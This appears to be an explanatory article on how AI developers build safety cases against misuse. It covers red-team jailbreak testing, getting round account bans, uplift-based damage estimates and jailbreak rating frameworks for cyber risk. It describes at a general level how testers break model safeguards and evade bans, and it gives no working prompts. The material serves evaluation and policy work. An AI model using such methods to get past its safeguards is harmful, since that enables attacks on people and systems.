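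Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the whole argument for a hypothetical developer. The main claim is that the guarded model doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold, T, which the developer sets beforehand. T might be a number of deaths a year or an amount of financial damage. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that setting thresholds for what a test measures lets a developer make release decisions that others can follow.

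Clymer and colleagues consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer's experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get the model to answer them. An answer scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unguarded model's. A curve shows how many requests each red-teamer has gotten answered after each hour of work. This curve is more informative than the time to the first universal jailbreak because it also records partial successes and slow progress.

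The developer tests bans separately, because repeatedly banning red-teamers would waste their hours. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells its members whenever they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A second team finds out how large that penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

The developer then puts the results into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates how much harm novices would cause with and without the AI system, and the difference between the two. The calculation uses how long an attack takes and how long people are willing to spend on one. Safeguards reduce risk by making attacks take longer, so more people give up or never start.

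### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 people a year consider a certain cyberattack, which takes a novice 500 hours without AI and 200 hours with an unguarded model. Half of them would spend at least 100 hours on it, a quarter would spend at least 200, and the share keeps halving with each further 100 hours. One in ten of those who put in the required time succeeds, and each success does $5 million of damage.

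The first input is the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Testers took 60 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost eight accounts in the process. The second team found that replacing an account takes five hours, so replacing all eight would take 40. The safeguards therefore add 100 hours to the attack, bringing the total to 300.

| Situation | Hours per attack | People who persist | Extra damage per year from AI |
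|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 500 | 31 | None |
| Unguarded model | 200 | 250 | $109 million |
| Safeguards that add 100 hours | 300 | 125 | $47 million |
| Safeguards that add 300 hours | 500 | 31 | None |

In this example, safeguards that testers broke in 60 hours still prevent more than half of the extra damage. They would prevent all of it if breaking them took 300 hours, the time that the model saves attackers. Breakable safeguards can therefore be good enough, and a developer could reasonably release a model even after testers had found a universal jailbreak.

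The estimated damage is proportional to the number of capable attackers. With 10,000 people considering the attack instead of 1,000, the same safeguards leave $470 million of extra damage. A developer can't learn from red-teaming which of the two numbers is right. Clymer and colleagues rely for inputs like this one on surveys of threat experts, who could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

A ban helps only as much as it delays the attacker. If resellers can supply a new account in half an hour, the eight bans add four hours instead of 40, and the extra damage rises from $47 million to $65 million. A developer that counts bans without finding out how quickly attackers can replace accounts will overestimate its protection.

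A successful jailbreak should do less harm if it also makes the model worse at its work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but more capable models lost less. A developer may therefore lower its estimate of harm for a weaker model, but not for the models that cause most concern in cybersecurity.

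Statistical uncertainty about how long it takes to find a jailbreak carries over into the estimate of damage. If the 60 hours came from finding a single jailbreak, the 95% interval for the average time to find one is 16 to 2,370 hours. Even with the cost of bans held fixed, the extra damage could then be anywhere from $69 million to nothing. A safety case that gave only the central estimate of $47 million would leave out most of this uncertainty.

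### How fast the developer has to respond

So far, each attacker in the example has had to find a jailbreak alone. If one of them publishes a jailbreak, the others can use it too, and the safeguards won't stop it until the developer patches it. Until then, damage runs at $109 million a year, the rate without safeguards.

Suppose the developer's threshold is $50 million a year and the estimated risk with the safeguards working is $47 million, which passes. A leak that stays open for a month adds about $5 million and takes the total over the threshold, but one that the developer closes within a week adds only about $1 million and keeps the total below it. The release decision in this case depends on how fast the developer can patch, even though the search time that testers measured is the same for both leaks.

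Clymer and colleagues build this into the argument with three policies. The developer doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above T. It keeps paying people after release to attack the safeguards and to follow black markets and social media as criminals would. It acts before the estimate crosses T, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. The example allows a month for this, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. The developer also has to forecast what would happen over that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working altogether.

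The hypothetical developer does more than most real ones appear to do. It retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, which makes sense if the seller hasn't already sold copies to other buyers.

### Where cyber strains the argument

The safety case has to show that the model would dangerously help only novices. That may be true for some biological threats, where an expert gains less from a chatbot. It is hard to believe of a model as capable as Astra, and the suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code in 2025 was already skilled. A professional group might readily put in 300 extra hours of work, so safeguards that deter nearly all novices could do almost nothing to stop the most damaging attackers.

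A cyber safety case would therefore need a separate calculation for organised criminals and states, with fewer attackers, much more patience and more harm per success. Red-teamers would also have to be at least as good as these attackers for the test to give a cautious estimate of risk. Clymer and colleagues only need testers who are better than novices, which is fairly easy to arrange.

Another required claim is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. OpenAI once gave UK AISI a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so developers can't take this for granted. A developer could check it by rerunning a small set of known attacks on the public product on release day.

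The uplift model also measures harm against what attackers could do already. That is sensible for one company's decision, but when several companies use it, no single company's safety case covers the combined risk. If five developers each release an AI model that adds $49 million of expected damage against a threshold of $50 million, all five pass, though together they add $245 million. Worse, each badly protected model becomes part of the existing risk, so the next developer can say that its own weak safeguards add little.

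### Rating one jailbreak

A full safety case takes months to build, and a security team that receives a jailbreak report needs a quicker method. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 for roughly this purpose. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that it should help organisations decide which cyber jailbreaks to fix first. Tom's Hardware compares it to CVSS, which the security industry uses to score software flaws.

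The framework scores four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

Suppose a procedure gets a guarded model to write exploits for unknown flaws about as well as the unguarded model would, and also works for malware without a redesign. An expert has to steer the model by hand after every refusal, and the testers who found the procedure had privileged access to the monitor's reasoning.

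| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Close to the model without safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 0 |
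| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

The example scores 6 out of 12. A widely known trick that gets a model to flood a single website with traffic could also score 6. It would score 0 for what it adds to an attacker's abilities, because criminals already sell that service, and 0 for breadth, because it does nothing else. It would score 3 on each of the other two criteria, because any novice can look it up and run it.

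These two jailbreaks need different treatment, so the Forum doesn't rely on the sum alone. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. The ceiling stops the website trick from being rated high merely because it is easy, and the floor stops the exploit procedure from being rated low merely because it is awkward to use. The developer still can't ignore a report that scores zero for gain, but ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with it.

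Under Anthropic's draft scale of July 2026, scoring stops if the jailbreak gives no capability gain. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already exposed a severe flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak combines dangerously with another known weakness.

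Ratings under either system can become outdated suddenly. If someone posts the invented procedure online, its discovery score rises from 0 to 3. If someone else writes software that handles the refusals, its deployment score may also rise from 0 to 3. Together, these changes would raise the total from 6 to 12 with no change to the model. Ratings can also fall, because the capability gain shrinks as public tools improve. A developer therefore needs to rescore its open reports regularly.

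The discovery score also treats inside access and time differently from the published tests. UK AISI's experts developed jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in hours, with privileged access. The short time suggests the jailbreaks were easy to find, but the need for privileged access points to a low score. That low score would be badly wrong if an outsider could find the same jailbreak in 50 hours with an ordinary account.

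The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and will try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. It could usefully test whether separate teams give the same report the same scores. If one company's staff score the capability gain as 1 and another's score it as 3, the common scale will mostly hide their disagreement.

### What would stop a release

A rating helps a company decide how urgently to fix a jailbreak. Developers decide separately, under their own safety policies, whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

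OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm before the company deployed a highly capable model. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more specific about tests, and required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. This standard applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had no formal counterpart for cyberattacks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

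Neither 2025 policy specified a number of hours or said that a universal jailbreak would stop a release. Under its policy, OpenAI could judge for itself how much risk was sufficiently small. Anthropic's policy referred to realistic access, so Anthropic could discount an attack that depended on seeing inside the safeguards. OpenAI therefore didn't obviously break its own rule when it released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in their cyber safeguards, and it is hard to say what test result would have made releasing them a violation.

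The Frontier Model Forum says in a technical report on managing cyber risk that its member companies set the thresholds, judge which safeguards are sufficient, and weigh their models' benefits to defenders.

Those benefits are a large part of the developers' case. Anthropic argues that reports of flaws help defenders, who learn what to fix, more than they help attackers, and notes that the US government has long held this view about disclosing vulnerabilities. If a model adds $47 million in damage a year but helps defenders prevent $100 million in damage, withholding it makes the world less safe. The developers also argue that the remaining layers, account bans and patches can still stop an attacker who has a jailbreak.

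This argument is good enough to reject a rule that any universal jailbreak must stop a release. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so such a rule would either ban all capable models or reward developers for not looking for jailbreaks. The argument is weaker as a defence of a particular release, because defenders could get some of the benefit without the model being public. If vetted defenders could get $80 million of the $100 million through trusted access, public release would add only $20 million of benefit against $47 million of damage. The comparison would favour public release if many small organisations needed the model but couldn't pass the vetting. Developers would have to show which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

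Critics also doubt that companies should make the judgement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that Russian criminals have already used jailbreaks in cyberattacks, and consider even narrow jailbreaks dangerous when they unlock a high-risk subject. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies currently decide for themselves how much protection is enough. It proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance.

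The law does little to settle what level of risk should prevent a release. The White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking capabilities in August 2026, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary, and the framework covers tests of capabilities, not safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify a result that would forbid a release. In METR's (2025) example of a framework a developer might adopt, which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, the developer analyses the risks and decides whether to accept them.

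A developer could make a firmer commitment without waiting for a law. It could promise not to release a model until testers with inside access had spent 300 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout long cyber tasks. Eight people could do that testing in a week. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, finding no such jailbreak in 300 hours would show with 95% confidence that these testers need more than 100 hours on average to find one.

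Even fairly good safeguards would often fail a 300-hour test. If jailbreaks took 300 hours to find on average, testers would find one 63% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a developer would need safeguards that take about 3,000 hours to break on average. The developer could choose a lower bar, or use the full safety case to argue that bans and fast patching make up for a short search. GPT-5.6 would very likely have failed the 300-hour test during UK AISI's rounds. OpenAI would then have had to fix the jailbreaks and let UK AISI try again before the launch.
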